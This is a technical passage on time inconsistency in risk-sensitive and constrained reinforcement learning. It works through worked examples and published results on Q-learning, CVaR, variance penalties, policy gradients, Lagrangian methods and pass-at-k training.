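*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows this in a problem with two decisions. An agent carries goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take an indirect route, a direct route with pirates, or a teleporter that sometimes fails. A failure ends the episode.

| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Average time |
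|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 1 | 12 |
| A to B | Direct | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| A to B | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 1 | 10 |
| B to A | Direct | 0.9 | 7.9 |
| B to A | Teleport | 0.85 | 0 |

The goal is to minimise the average time per episode, provided that the whole trip succeeds with a probability of at least 0.88. There are nine deterministic plans. Each cell below gives the chance of success and the average time:

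| Outward route | Indirect back | Direct back | Teleport back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1, 22 | 0.9, 19.9 | 0.85, 12 |
| Direct | 0.9, 14.5 | 0.81, 12.61 | 0.765, 5.5 |
| Teleport | 0.85, 8.5 | 0.765, 6.715 | 0.7225, 0 |

Three plans meet the limit: II, ID and DI, where the first letter stands for the outward route and the second for the return route. The best is DI, with an average time of 14.5.

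A Q-learner that applies the limit at each state ends up with ID instead of DI, although ID takes 5.4 units longer and succeeds no more often. At B, the teleporter succeeds too rarely, while the other two routes both succeed at least 88% of the time, so the learner takes Direct, the faster of the two. The estimates at A already reflect this choice, because Q-learning values an action by what the agent will do next. Going out by Direct now leads to a success rate of 0.81 and going out by Teleport to 0.765, both too low, so the learner takes Indirect.

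The mistake at B has the same source as the reversal in Haviv's example. One in ten episodes that start with Direct never gets to B. To reach 0.88 overall, the remaining episodes must succeed with probability at least $0.88/0.9$, or about 0.978, and only Indirect is that safe. The learner at B applies the original 0.88 instead. Remembering past rewards doesn't help, since an agent at B has not completed a trip yet, whichever way it came.

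ID is also the equilibrium policy that backward induction among selves produces. The learner has no notion of later selves, but its estimates at A take its real choice at B as given, just as an equilibrium agent does. (A hard limit can leave the game between selves without a solution, but here the safe outward route provides one.)

A naive agent re-plans at each state. At A it finds the best plan, DI, and takes Direct. At B it plans again and takes Direct a second time. It therefore carries out DD, which is fast, at 12.61, but succeeds only 81% of the time. This breaks the agent's limit, although each plan met the limit when the agent made it.

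ID makes sense for separate decision-makers at A and B who can't hold each other to a plan. An operator who could have committed to DI in advance gets no benefit in exchange for the extra 5.4 units.

Local choice can also be too cautious. Vamplew and colleagues use an example from earlier planning work by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati, in which the agent must succeed with a probability of at least 0.6. With probability 0.8, it reaches a branch where the only acceptable option succeeds 75% of the time. With probability 0.2, it reaches a second branch, where one option always succeeds at a cost of 50 and another succeeds half the time at a cost of 10. The lower-cost option is good enough when judged from the start, because the overall probability of success is then 0.7. An agent that applies the 0.6 limit within the second branch rejects that option and chooses the certain one, which raises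 the average cost from 27 to 35.

### Prices and mixtures

A fixed penalty for failure can't make DI the best plan either. At a penalty of 90 time units per failure, II and TI are equally good and both are better than DI. Above 90 the agent prefers II, and below 90 it prefers TI or, at still lower penalties, TT.

However, an agent that chooses randomly between plans can beat DI. If it follows TI in 65% of episodes and II in the rest, it succeeds with probability 0.9025 and takes 13.225 units on average, both better than DI. Following TI in 80% of episodes and II in 20% cuts the average time further, to 11.2, and lowers the chance of success to exactly the limit of 0.88. TI and II both return by the indirect route, so the agent needs to randomise only at A, as the linear program predicts for a single limit.

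Vamplew and colleagues object that behaviour that varies this much between episodes may be unacceptable, and that some users will want the best deterministic plan. They also consider applying the limit to each episode separately, which would remove the time inconsistency. Every trip would then have to succeed, so the only acceptable plan would be II, with a time of 22.

A learner could also store, at each state, the averages of every continuation that might be part of a good plan, pass these sets back to A, and choose a plan there. This would find DI. The agent would then have to identify at B which continuation belongs to the plan it chose at A, and existing algorithms don't always keep track of this when transitions are random. The sets also vary in size, which makes them hard to represent with a neural network.

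### Twenty runs of each repair

Ding and colleagues trained the standard multi-objective Q-learner on Space Traders 20 times, for 20,000 episodes each. It finished with ID in 13 runs, II in four, IT (which doesn't even meet the limit) in two, and DI, the best plan, in one. They repeated the test with a learning rate that shrinks to zero, so that the estimates settle by the end of training, and all 20 runs ended with ID. Better estimates made the learner more consistent but kept it from finding the best plan, which it had found in the first test only because of noise.

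They also tried three repairs. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended with the best plan.

| Method | Constant learning rate | Shrinking learning rate | Altered task, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0 | – |
| Penalty for failing | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Statistics on other episodes | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Choice among whole plans | 14 | 20 | – |

The first repair gives a reward of −1 for a failure on either leg and rescales the limit from 0.88 to 0.76 to match. It works because the algorithm adds the *average* reward of each action to the agent's running total, rather than the reward the agent actually received. An agent that reaches B by the direct route has not failed, but its total is −0.1 because one in ten such trips fails. Taking Direct again would bring the total to 0.7, which is below 0.76, so the agent returns by Indirect. The total reflects episodes that never reached B,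 much as the remaining allowance does in the constrained problem.

This depends on when the penalty arrives. Ding and colleagues delayed the penalty by adding one more state to the direct route, so the running total at B was zero again. None of the 20 runs then found DI, and 14 ended with ID.

The second repair, MOSS, estimates how often the agent visits the current state and its average return in episodes that don't visit that state. MOSS combines these with the estimates for the current state, which gives the agent at B the information it lacked and lets it judge its action by the average over all episodes. MOSS does well on the original task. But when Ding and colleagues swapped the travel times of the two legs, making ID the best plan, MOSS still chose DI in 15 of 20 runs, and in all 20 with a shrinking learning rate.

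The problem comes from the statistics, which include episodes in which the agent was exploring and failed to reach B. The agent therefore underestimates its chance of reaching B under a plan that always gets there, and requires more safety on the return leg than it needs. Because this bias happens to favour DI, the good results on the original task are weak evidence for the method.

The third repair is precommitment. The agent learns the average return of each of the nine plans, picks one plan at A and follows it to the end. With a shrinking learning rate, it always finds DI. However, it needs an estimate for every deterministic plan, and three actions in each of ten states give 59,049 plans.

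### Small errors near a threshold

Choosing among whole plans removes the conflict between A and B, so this method's six failures at the constant learning rate must come from noise. A rough calculation shows why there are so many. The learning rate was 0.01, so each estimate is effectively an average over about the last 200 episodes that used the plan. The best plan, DI, succeeds 90% of the time. Over 200 episodes this rate has a standard deviation of about two percentage points, which is as large as DI's margin above the limit of 0.88. Its estimate will therefore be below the limit about one time in six.

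Ding and colleagues show a run in which lucky streaks twice made even DD, whose true success rate is 81%, look like the best plan, first just before episode 10,000 and again around episode 18,000. In an ordinary problem, noise of this size would do little damage, because the agent would confuse only actions with similar values. Near a threshold, though, a small error can make the agent prefer a far worse plan. Ding and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with neural networks, which add their own errors.

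Errors can do harm even when they are the same for every action. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024), a submarine chooses among ten plans that trade treasure against time. If the agent overestimates everything by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the plans correctly. But suppose the goal is to get the most treasure within 13 steps. One plan brings 18.5 units of treasure in 14 steps and ranks eighth. Time is counted as a negative number, so adding 2.5 to all estimates makes this plan appear to take 11.5 steps, and it moves up to first place. In 1,000 simulated choices for each size of error, even the smallest errors led to many wrong choices under such a threshold, and larger ones made almost every choice wrong. This is a practical concern because Q-learning is known to overestimate values.

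The learner can also create the spread in returns that misleads it. In another of their examples, the environment is deterministic. There are three returns, and the utility is twice the first minus the product of the other two. From the starting state, the agent can go to a state where both actions have a utility of 9, with returns of $(7,-1,-5)$ and $(7,-5,-1)$. Or it can go to a state where the best it can get is $(8,-3,-3)$, with a utility of 7.

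An agent that breaks the tie at random learns an average of $(7,-3,-3)$ for the first option. The utility of that average is only 5, so the agent goes to the second state. The later self is indifferent between its two actions, but the starting self would much prefer that it always choose the same one. Ties cause the same problem in the game between selves.

Always breaking ties the same way reduced the share of runs that ended with the wrong policy by almost 30 percentage points. It did not eliminate the problem, because the agent's estimates keep changing during training and it still switches between the two actions. Lowering one of the returns by just 0.0001, which removes the tie, let nearly every run find the best policy.

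### Picking the best tail at every state

For tail risk, the counterpart of the Space Traders learner comes from distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of future returns for each action. Several well-known algorithms picked, at every state, the action whose distribution had the best CVaR, but it was unclear what they converged to. Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that in general they reach neither the policy with the best CVaR of the total return nor the one with the best nested CVaR, the two policies a designer might have wanted.

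The proof consists of two small problems, one for each half of the claim. Both involve a gamble that returns 0 if two fair coins both land tails and 1 otherwise. Let $\alpha$ be 0.4.

Before either toss in the first problem, the agent chooses between the gamble and a certain return of 0.1. The worst 40% of episodes under the gamble are the 25% that return 0 and another 15% that return 1, so its CVaR is 0.375. This exceeds 0.1, so the rule selects the gamble. The gamble's nested value is 0, as in the earlier game with two tosses, so the rule does not select the nested optimum, which is the certain 0.1.

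In the second problem, the first toss always takes place. Heads ends the episode with a return of 1. After tails, the agent can toss the second coin or take a certain 0.1. At that point the second toss has a CVaR of 0, so an agent following the rule takes the 0.1. Half of all episodes then return 0.1, so the CVaR measured from the start is 0.1. Always tossing the second coin would have given a CVaR of 0.375, so the rule doesn't produce the policy with the best CVaR of the total return. That best policy needs no memory in this problem, and an agent that tracked its past reward but re-evaluated its CVaR after tails would still take the 0.1.

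If the rule's estimates settle, they do settle on something definite, namely an equilibrium policy. Each self picks the action with the best CVaR, measured from its own state, given the actions that later selves will really take. The nested measure gives a different answer because it replaces everything after the next step with a single cautious number, whereas the learner keeps the true distribution. (The methods that track a changing risk level fail for an unrelated reason.)

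The difference also shows up in tasks less contrived than the two coins. Lim and Malik trained agents on a problem with three decisions, each between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a reward with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Over three steps the mean triples, but the standard deviation grows more slowly because good and bad luck partly cancel. Choosing the riskier reward at all three steps is therefore best when $\alpha$ is above about 0.63. For the last decision considered alone, the riskier reward is better only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.83. Between these levels, an agent that picks the action with the best CVaR at each state chooses the safer reward at the last step, even though the riskier one would give a better CVaR over the whole task.

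In the Atari game *Asterix*, agents trained this way for 30 million steps had a lower average return than risk-neutral agents. They also had a worse CVaR at $\alpha = 0.25$, which the training was meant to improve. This comparison covers one game and three training runs, and longer training might change the result.

In Lim and Malik's own method, the agent carries a threshold from the start, as in Bäuerle and Ott's, and picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below it. They prove that if the best policy is unique and depends only on the current state, an agent that has learned the correct distributions for it will follow it. Their method did better than the per-state rule in the three-step problem, in *Asterix*, and in deciding when to exercise stock options, using prices from 2016 to 2019 that it had not trained on. Whether training converges to the correct distributions is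 an open question. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that the method's behaviour is generally unknown until the current policy is optimal.

Researchers have nevertheless kept using the per-state rule. Muni and colleagues list algorithms from 2018 to 2024 that are built on it, the last appearing two years after the counterexamples.

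### A penalty that is really a price

Two systems from 2026 penalise variance at every decision, with quite different results. Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, start from mean minus $\beta$ times variance and build the penalty into the Q-learning update:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha_t\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') - \beta\,\hat\sigma(s',a')\big] - Q(s,a)\right)$$

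Here $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $\hat\sigma$ is a capped estimate of spread. The value estimates provably converge to a unique solution. The proof treats $\hat\sigma$ as fixed and requires only that it be bounded, so $\hat\sigma$ doesn't have to be accurate.

Such a weak requirement is a hint that the solution isn't the mean-variance optimum, which is hard to compute even with a perfect model. Writing $\tilde Q = Q - \beta\hat\sigma$ shows what it is instead:

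$$\tilde Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta\,\hat\sigma(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a')\Big]$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation with $\beta\hat\sigma(s,a)$ subtracted from the reward for each action. A plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal at later steps, because the method has replaced the original objective with an ordinary reward.

The replacement can differ greatly from the original. Suppose that $\hat\sigma$ were exactly the variance of the return that follows each action, and that the only randomness were a coin toss at the end of a ten-step corridor. Every step has the same uncertain return ahead of it, so without discounting, the agent would count the variance from that one toss ten times.

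The published pseudocode introduces a second discrepancy. The update is computed as if later choices took the penalty into account, but the agent chooses its actions by $Q$, which omits the penalty on the current action. In the Safe/Enter problem, both actions at $y$ have deterministic outcomes, so an accurate $\hat\sigma$ gives no penalty there. $Q$ is then 2.5 for Enter and 1.8 for Safe, so the agent enters and takes $b$, like the naive agent, however large $\beta$ is.

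In practice, $\hat\sigma$ measures either how much the estimate $Q(s,a)$ has moved during training, or how much ten copies of the table differ when each is trained on a random half of the experience. Neither is the variance of the return. If learning rates shrink to zero, as the theorem requires, the copies should approach the same values and their penalty should vanish. At a constant rate the copies continue to differ, and they differ more where rewards are random, so the penalty is a rough guide to risk.

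A rough guide is sometimes enough. Panda and colleagues tested the first version on a grid with a central zone where rewards were random but had the same average as elsewhere. With $\beta = 0.1$, the variance of the return fell from about 3,000 to about 500, with little change in the mean. The agent had no conflict to resolve, since it only had to find the random zone and walk around it.

On a harder problem, a simulation of superconducting wire production, Panda and colleagues used a related method that adjusts the policy directly. The standard deviation of the return fell from 6.78 without a penalty to 2.52 at $\beta = 0.01$, but rose to 4.16 at $\beta = 1$. If a policy truly maximises mean minus $\beta$ times variance, a larger $\beta$ can never increase the variance. They attribute the rise to the penalty outweighing the reward, after which the agent settles into nearly constant actions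 that do poorly over a whole episode.

### An inspection planner close to the frontier

*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) applies the variance penalty to the return itself. A spacecraft starts at one of five satellites and has 25 days to inspect as many of the others as it can reach. Some inspections bring a bonus of 2.5 if they succeed, but fail with probability 0.15 and then incur a penalty of 8. The agent learns the distribution of the remaining return for each possible next target, and picks the target with the highest mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. It uses the same rule to predict its later choices, so it also seeks an equilibrium.

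Each mission has only 4 to 24 possible orders of visits, so Abdin could list them all and calculate the highest average return that any policy achieves at a given variance over 4,000 test missions.

| $\lambda$ | Average return | Variance | Best average at that variance | Missions with a negative return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | 9.38 | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 8.22 | 10.0% |
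| 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 7.07 | 7.5% |

The learned policies achieve 94 to 96% of the best possible average. Abdin explains their lower tails using the two kinds of variance in the law of total variance. The benchmark's variance includes differences between missions with valuable targets and missions with poor ones, so optimizing for the benchmark creates an incentive to collect less on rich missions. The agent's learning doesn't account for these differences because its mission is already given. The learned policies instead reduce risk by avoiding failed inspections.

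This can account for part of the gap in average return, but probably not most of it. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent ignores variance and there is no conflict, yet it still falls short by 0.42, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 for the cautious agents. Ordinary learning error would explain a gap that hardly changes with $\lambda$.

An operator may well prefer the learned policies anyway. The two cautious agents end with a negative return in 10.0% and 7.5% of missions, compared with 14.2% and 11.6% for benchmark policies with about the same variance. The benchmark is better at keeping the pooled variance low, but that matters little to someone who fears a failed mission.

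The good results are also partly due to the structure of the problem. Whether an inspection succeeds affects the score but not the fuel, the time or the remaining targets. The variances of the separate inspections in a mission therefore add up, and mean minus $\lambda$ times variance becomes a sum with one term per inspection. As a result, the plan that is best at the start of a mission stays best until its end. In a harder test, a failed inspection could damage the spacecraft and so change the return the agent can expect from the rest of the mission. The plan that was best at the start might then no longer be best at a later step.

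## What gradient-based learners end up with

Value-based learners go wrong because they apply the objective separately at each state. A policy-gradient learner instead adjusts a list of numbers $\theta$ that its policy depends on, such as the weights of a neural network. It runs episodes from the start state, scores them as a group, and changes $\theta$ slightly in the direction that raises the score. Its target is the precommitted policy because it never re-evaluates the objective at $y$, but whether it reaches that policy depends on the shape of the score.

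### One score for whole episodes

For one episode, let $z = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. This is the direction in which $\theta$ must move to make the actions of that episode more likely. The gradient of an ordinary expected return is $\mathbb{E}[G\,z]$, so the learner makes actions more likely in proportion to the return of the episode they belong to. For a utility $u(v_1,\dots,v_n)$ of several expected returns, the chain rule gives

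$$\nabla_\theta u = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial v_i}\,G_i\Big) z\right].$$

A gradient-based learner can treat the problem as ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed weight on each return, as long as it recalculates the weights whenever the policy changes. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) proves this for any differentiable function of the occupancy measure. The reward for taking an action in a given state is then the derivative of that function with respect to how often the agent takes that action in that state.

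For mean minus variance, with $v = \mathbb{E}[G]$, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(G - \lambda G^2 + 2\lambda v\,G\right) z\right].$$

Apart from a constant, the expression in round brackets is $G - \lambda(G-v)^2$, which is the utility with a guessed mean, where the guess always equals the current policy's average. A learner that currently enters and takes $a$ in the Safe/Enter problem therefore uses a guess of 2. Under this guess, $b$ is worth less than $a$, so the learner does not switch to $b$.

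### Two averages from one episode

The gradient contains the product $v\,\mathbb{E}[G z]$, and the learner has to estimate both averages. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, point out that a single episode can't give an unbiased estimate of this product, much as a single observation can't give an estimate of a variance. If the learner uses the episode's own return in place of $v$, then $-\lambda G^2 + 2\lambda v G$ becomes $+\lambda G^2$, and the learner maximises $\mathbb{E}[G] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]$, which rewards spread.

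One remedy is to estimate $v$ from different episodes than those that supply $G z$. In a batch, the learner can pair each episode with the average return of the others. Tamar and colleagues instead keep running estimates of the mean and variance, and update them with larger steps than the policy. The ratio of the policy's step size to that of the estimates shrinks toward zero during training, which lets the estimates track the changing policy. They prove that the method converges to a local optimum.

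Tamar and colleagues ran their test on a portfolio with two assets. The investor can sell one at any time, while the other pays more but ties up the money for a period and may default. Limiting the variance produced a less risky policy with a lower gain than maximising the average did. Maximising the Sharpe ratio of the total return (its mean divided by its standard deviation) produced an investor that almost never bought the risky asset. Tamar and colleagues took this as a sign that other risk measures may be more sensible.

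*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine measures of spread in two standard policy-gradient algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO. Penalties based on variance made the updates unstable. Agents trained with the Gini deviation or the CVaR deviation (the gap between the average return and the average of the worst returns) consistently earned high returns and still learned to avoid risk.

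### Three places to stop

Even with exact gradients, the learner may stop at the wrong policy. In the Safe/Enter problem, let $p$ be the probability of Enter and $q$ the probability of $b$ at $y$. Under $\mathbb{E}[G] - 4\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$, the score is

$$1.8 + p\,(0.04 - 2.3q) + p^2(0.4+q)^2.$$

Suppose the learner adjusts $p$ and $q$ directly, in small steps, and keeps both between 0 and 1. Where it stops depends on where it starts:

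| Starting $p$ and $q$ | Final behaviour | Score | Agent that behaves this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Enter, then $a$ | 2 | Precommitted |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | Safe | 1.8 | Equilibrium |
| 0.95 and 0.9 | Enter, then $b$ | 1.5 | Naive |

The derivatives show why the learner stays at each of these policies. At $p=1$, $q=0$, raising $q$ lowers the score at a rate of 1.5, and lowering $p$ lowers it at a rate of 0.36. At $p=1$, $q=1$, lowering $q$ lowers the score at a rate of 0.5, and lowering $p$ lowers it at a rate of 1.66. At $p=0$, changing $q$ has no effect, and raising $p$ changes the score at a rate of $0.04 - 2.3q$, which is negative if $q$ is above about 0.017.

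Switching from $b$ to $a$ all at once would raise the score from 1.5 to 2. But when the agent always enters, the score is $2 - 1.5q + q^2$, which falls as $q$ drops from 1 to 0.75 and exceeds its starting value only when $q$ is below 0.5. The score falls at first because the average return under "Enter, then $b$" is 2.5, so returns of 2 and 3 are equally far from it and the larger one is better. The average has to come down before shifting toward $a$ raises the score.

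The learners match the three agents only in behaviour. The learner that stops at "Enter, then $b$" makes no plans and so has no false beliefs about them. The one that stops at Safe hasn't worked out what it would do at $y$. In the run in the table, it stops with $q$ at about 0.4, whereas the equilibrium policy takes $b$ with certainty. It avoids Enter because $b$ was still too likely while it was learning.

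Of the bad policies where learning can stop, Safe is also the easiest to leave. If the designer forces the agent to enter in at least 5% of episodes, those episodes keep lowering $q$, because $b$ looks too risky from the start. Once $q$ falls below about 0.025, entering more often raises the score, and the learner reaches the best plan. A softmax policy, which converts arbitrary numbers into nonzero probabilities, leaves Safe in the same way if the gradients are exact, though it may need very many steps.

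An agent that has learned "Enter, then $b$", however, stays there even if it takes Safe in 5% of episodes or the variance penalty is raised gradually during training. At $q=1$ the agent's two returns are equally likely, which maximizes their variance, so reducing $q$ slightly lowers the average but barely changes the variance. The plan is therefore a local optimum for every $\lambda$. Replacing variance with the Gini deviation doesn't help, since the two are equal whenever the only possible returns are 2 and 3. Training first for the highest average return also leads to this plan, as alternating updates do.

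### Goals without traps

A learner with a flexible enough policy doesn't face this problem when the objective is concave, as with the logarithmic form of Nash welfare. The objective may still be a complicated function of the policy parameters, but it is concave in the occupancy measure, a property the literature calls hidden convexity.

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, prove that every stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement, is then a global optimum. Their theorem assumes that

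- each achievable occupancy measure belongs to exactly one choice of parameters, and the set of parameters and the set of occupancy measures are both closed and convex;
- the occupancy measure varies smoothly with the parameters;
- a small change in the occupancy measure never requires a disproportionately large change in the parameters.

The argument is short. Let $d$ be the current occupancy measure, $d^*$ the best one and $F$ the goal. Moving a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the way from $d$ to $d^*$ gives, by concavity,

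$$F\big((1-\epsilon)d + \epsilon d^*\big) - F(d) \ \ge\ \epsilon\,\big(F(d^*) - F(d)\big).$$

Under the last assumption, the learner can make this move with a parameter change of order $\epsilon$. So unless the policy is already optimal, some small parameter change improves the score in proportion to its size. With exact gradients, the gap to the best score shrinks at least as fast as $1/k$ over $k$ steps.

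If Robbie gets the good with probability $x$ and Bobbie gets it otherwise, the product of their expected shares is $x(1-x)$. The slope of this product is $1-2x$, so gradient ascent leads to $x = 0.5$ from any starting point, and the learner's final policy is a fair coin toss. In the game over rewards, by contrast, each policy gave the good to one person, and only the average of the policies was fair.

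*Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and Hu, 2024) gives an example that the last assumption excludes. Minimising $-x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 becomes a linear problem with the substitution $u = x^2$. But the slope at $x=0$ is zero, so a gradient method that starts there never moves, even though it is at the worst point. The assumption fails here because a small change in $u$ near 0 requires a much larger change in $x$.

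States that the agent never visits cause a similar problem, even when the objective is a plain average. Suppose Safe gives 1.8, and Enter always leads to a state where $a$ gives 1 and $b$ gives 3. A learner that never enters, and would take $a$ if it did, can't improve by small steps, because entering more often lowers its average and changing its action in a state it never reaches has no effect. For policies with a separate probability for every state and action, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues therefore require every state to have some chance of being the starting state.

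In standard reinforcement learning, a designer can meet this requirement by starting some training episodes in unusual states, because a policy that is optimal from every state stays optimal under any mix of starting states. With a nonlinear objective, changing the mix can change which policy is optimal. In Haviv's problem, suppose half of the training episodes start at $y$. An agent that always takes $b$ spends 15% of its time in bad states in ordinary episodes and 10% in the others. The average is exactly 12.5%, so the agent meets the limit in training, but after deployment it spends 15% of its time in bad states.

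### What carries over to neural networks

Even a plain softmax policy does not meet the theorem's conditions as stated, because adding the same number to the scores of all actions in a state leaves the policy unchanged. *On the Convergence and Sample Efficiency of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient Method* (2021) therefore requires a one-to-one match only near the current parameters. In *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning*, Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use a similar assumption, which they call strong and hard to relax. It holds for policies with a separate entry for every state and action. Without concavity, they prove only that their method approaches a stationary point.

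Large problems also make the weights in the gradient harder to estimate, since these depend on the occupancy measure. Counting visits to each state fails when there are too many states to visit. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues instead fit a model of the visit frequencies, such as a neural network, to sampled states. The number of samples needed depends on the size of this model rather than on the number of states. In their grid worlds, counting did fairly well with 100 states but much worse than the fitted model with 1,000 and 10,000.

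Milosevic and Scherf argue that the missing guarantee matters less than it seems, because standard algorithms for deep networks already aim only for local improvement when the goal is an ordinary expected return, so a nonlinear goal doesn't change the nature of the task. Their argument is convincing for concave goals, but they underestimate the difficulty of variance penalties, which create new points where learning can get stuck. The Safe/Enter learner, which has only two parameters, would reach the best policy from every starting point if it maximised the average return. The three resting places appear only when the designer adds the variance penalty.

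Limited policies can trap a learner at a bad stationary point even with an ordinary reward. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, see only their own number, and do better when the numbers match. Matching on 1 is best, but matching on 0 is also a stationary point because neither agent gains by switching alone. If both agents could see the full state, the bad stationary point would disappear.

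*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) shows that hidden convexity can also fail when one policy has to work in several possible environments. For any two occupancy measures in a single environment, some policy produces their average. Computing that policy involves dividing the averaged measure by how often the agent visits each state. Because this frequency differs between environments, a policy that produces the average in one environment generally does not produce it in another.

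### A price that never settles

A limit on an expected cost is also compatible with concavity, yet the most common training method for it has a different problem. The method charges a price $\mu$ for each unit of cost. It alternates between improving the policy for the penalised reward $r - \mu c$ and adjusting the price:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\ \mu + \eta\,(\text{average cost} - B)\right\}$$

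Here $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while there is room to spare.

Theory supports the search for a penalty weight. If some policy stays strictly within the limit, the best score under the limit equals the best penalised score at the right weight. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis et al., 2025) extends this result to limits on the CVaR of single-step rewards, and shows that it nearly holds for neural networks that can approximate any policy closely. But equal scores don't ensure that the learner ends up with the right policy.

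In the altered version of Haviv's problem, where $a$ leads to a region without bad states, an agent that takes $b$ with probability $q$ earns $5+5q$ dollars a step and spends $0.1 + 0.05q$ of its time in bad states. The right price is \$100 and the right $q$ is 0.5. If the learner finds the best policy for each price, it always takes $b$ when the price is below \$100. Bad states then take up 15% of its time, so the price rises. Above \$100 it always takes $a$, bad states take up 10%, and the price falls. The policy keeps switching between the two, breaking the limit half of the time and earning \$5 a step instead of \$7.50 the rest of the time.

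Smaller policy steps don't fix this. The slope of the penalised score in $q$ is $5 - 0.05\mu$, so at a price of \$100 every $q$ has the same score and nothing holds the policy at the right mixture. The excess cost is $0.05(q - 0.5)$. As a result, $q$ falls when the price is above \$100, and the price rises when $q$ is above 0.5. With infinitely small steps, $q$ and $\mu$ circle the point $q = 0.5$, $\mu = 100$ forever. With finite steps that update both at once, they spiral outwards until $q$ reaches 0 or 1.

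Over a full cycle, however, $q$ averages 0.5. Guarantees for this method often apply to such an average, as they do in the game over rewards. The operator can achieve the average by storing the policies from training and drawing one at random for each robot. The fleet then stays within the limit, although some of its robots always take $b$. Engineers usually keep only the final policy, which depends on where in the cycle training stopped. Averaging the networks' weights can't replace the random draw, because it doesn't average what the policies do.

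In 2021, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proposed using the oscillation after deployment as well. They add the Lagrange multiplier to the agent's state and train one policy to act well at every value of it. The deployed agent keeps updating the multiplier from the costs it observes and changes its behaviour to match, so its average cost over time meets the limit. This suits long tasks in which the agent can return to the same choices, but in Haviv's problem the branches never rejoin. A robot at $y$ that updated the multiplier from its own costs would see a low cost, lower the multiplier and favour $b$, like the naive agent. The operator would have to calculate one multiplier for the whole fleet.

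Other methods make the last policy converge by giving the objective some curvature. The learner can maximise the reward minus $\tfrac{\rho}{2}$ times the square of any cost above the limit. In the altered problem, the optimum is then

$$q = 0.5 + \frac{2000}{\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 20{,}000$, the agent takes $b$ with probability 0.6 and spends 13% of its time in bad states. With $\rho = 200{,}000$, the figures are 0.51 and 12.55%. Each is a single randomised policy, and a slightly stricter limit would remove the remaining excess. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) applies such a penalty to agents that must explore widely while respecting limits. The penalised goal is still concave in the occupancy measure, so the proof can use hidden convexity to show that the last policy approaches the optimum. The proof again assumes a sufficiently flexible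 policy. Tamar and colleagues use the same kind of penalty to limit variance, but their penalised goal is not concave, so they can prove only local convergence.

Curvature in the penalty multiplier $\mu$ has a similar effect. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a cost limit as a game between the policy and an opponent who sets the multiplier. Before each policy step, its main algorithm takes several steps towards the worst multiplier for the current policy. The guarantee that the policy approaches a stationary point requires the score to be strongly concave in $\mu$, but the ordinary penalised score is linear in $\mu$. Subtracting $\mu^2/(2\rho)$ makes the score strongly concave, and the worst multiplier then produces exactly the squared penalty above. The algorithm converged when Liu and colleagues tested it on training a language model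 for safety.

### Rewarding one success in several attempts

Language-model training has made another nonlinear goal common. For problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, a user can ask for $k$ answers and keep one that passes the check. If a single answer to a prompt is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent answers is correct, known as pass-at-$k$, is

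$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Its derivative, $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, is the weight that training puts on improving $p$ for that prompt. Ordinary training, with $k=1$, gives every prompt a weight of 1.

| Success rate of one answer | Pass-at-8 | Weight in pass-at-8 training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.0000008 |

The gradient again multiplies averages, since it needs both $(1-p)^{k-1}$ and the gradient of $p$. Here this is easy to handle because the learner usually samples many answers per prompt anyway. Suppose it samples $n$ answers and $c$ of them are correct. It can give each correct answer a reward of

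$$k\,\binom{n-c}{k-1}\Big/\binom{n-1}{k-1}$$

and each wrong answer 0. The ratio is the chance that $k-1$ of the other answers, chosen at random, are all wrong, and it gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. With $n=8$ and $k=4$, a lone correct answer earns 4, two correct answers earn about 2.3 each, and six correct answers earn nothing.

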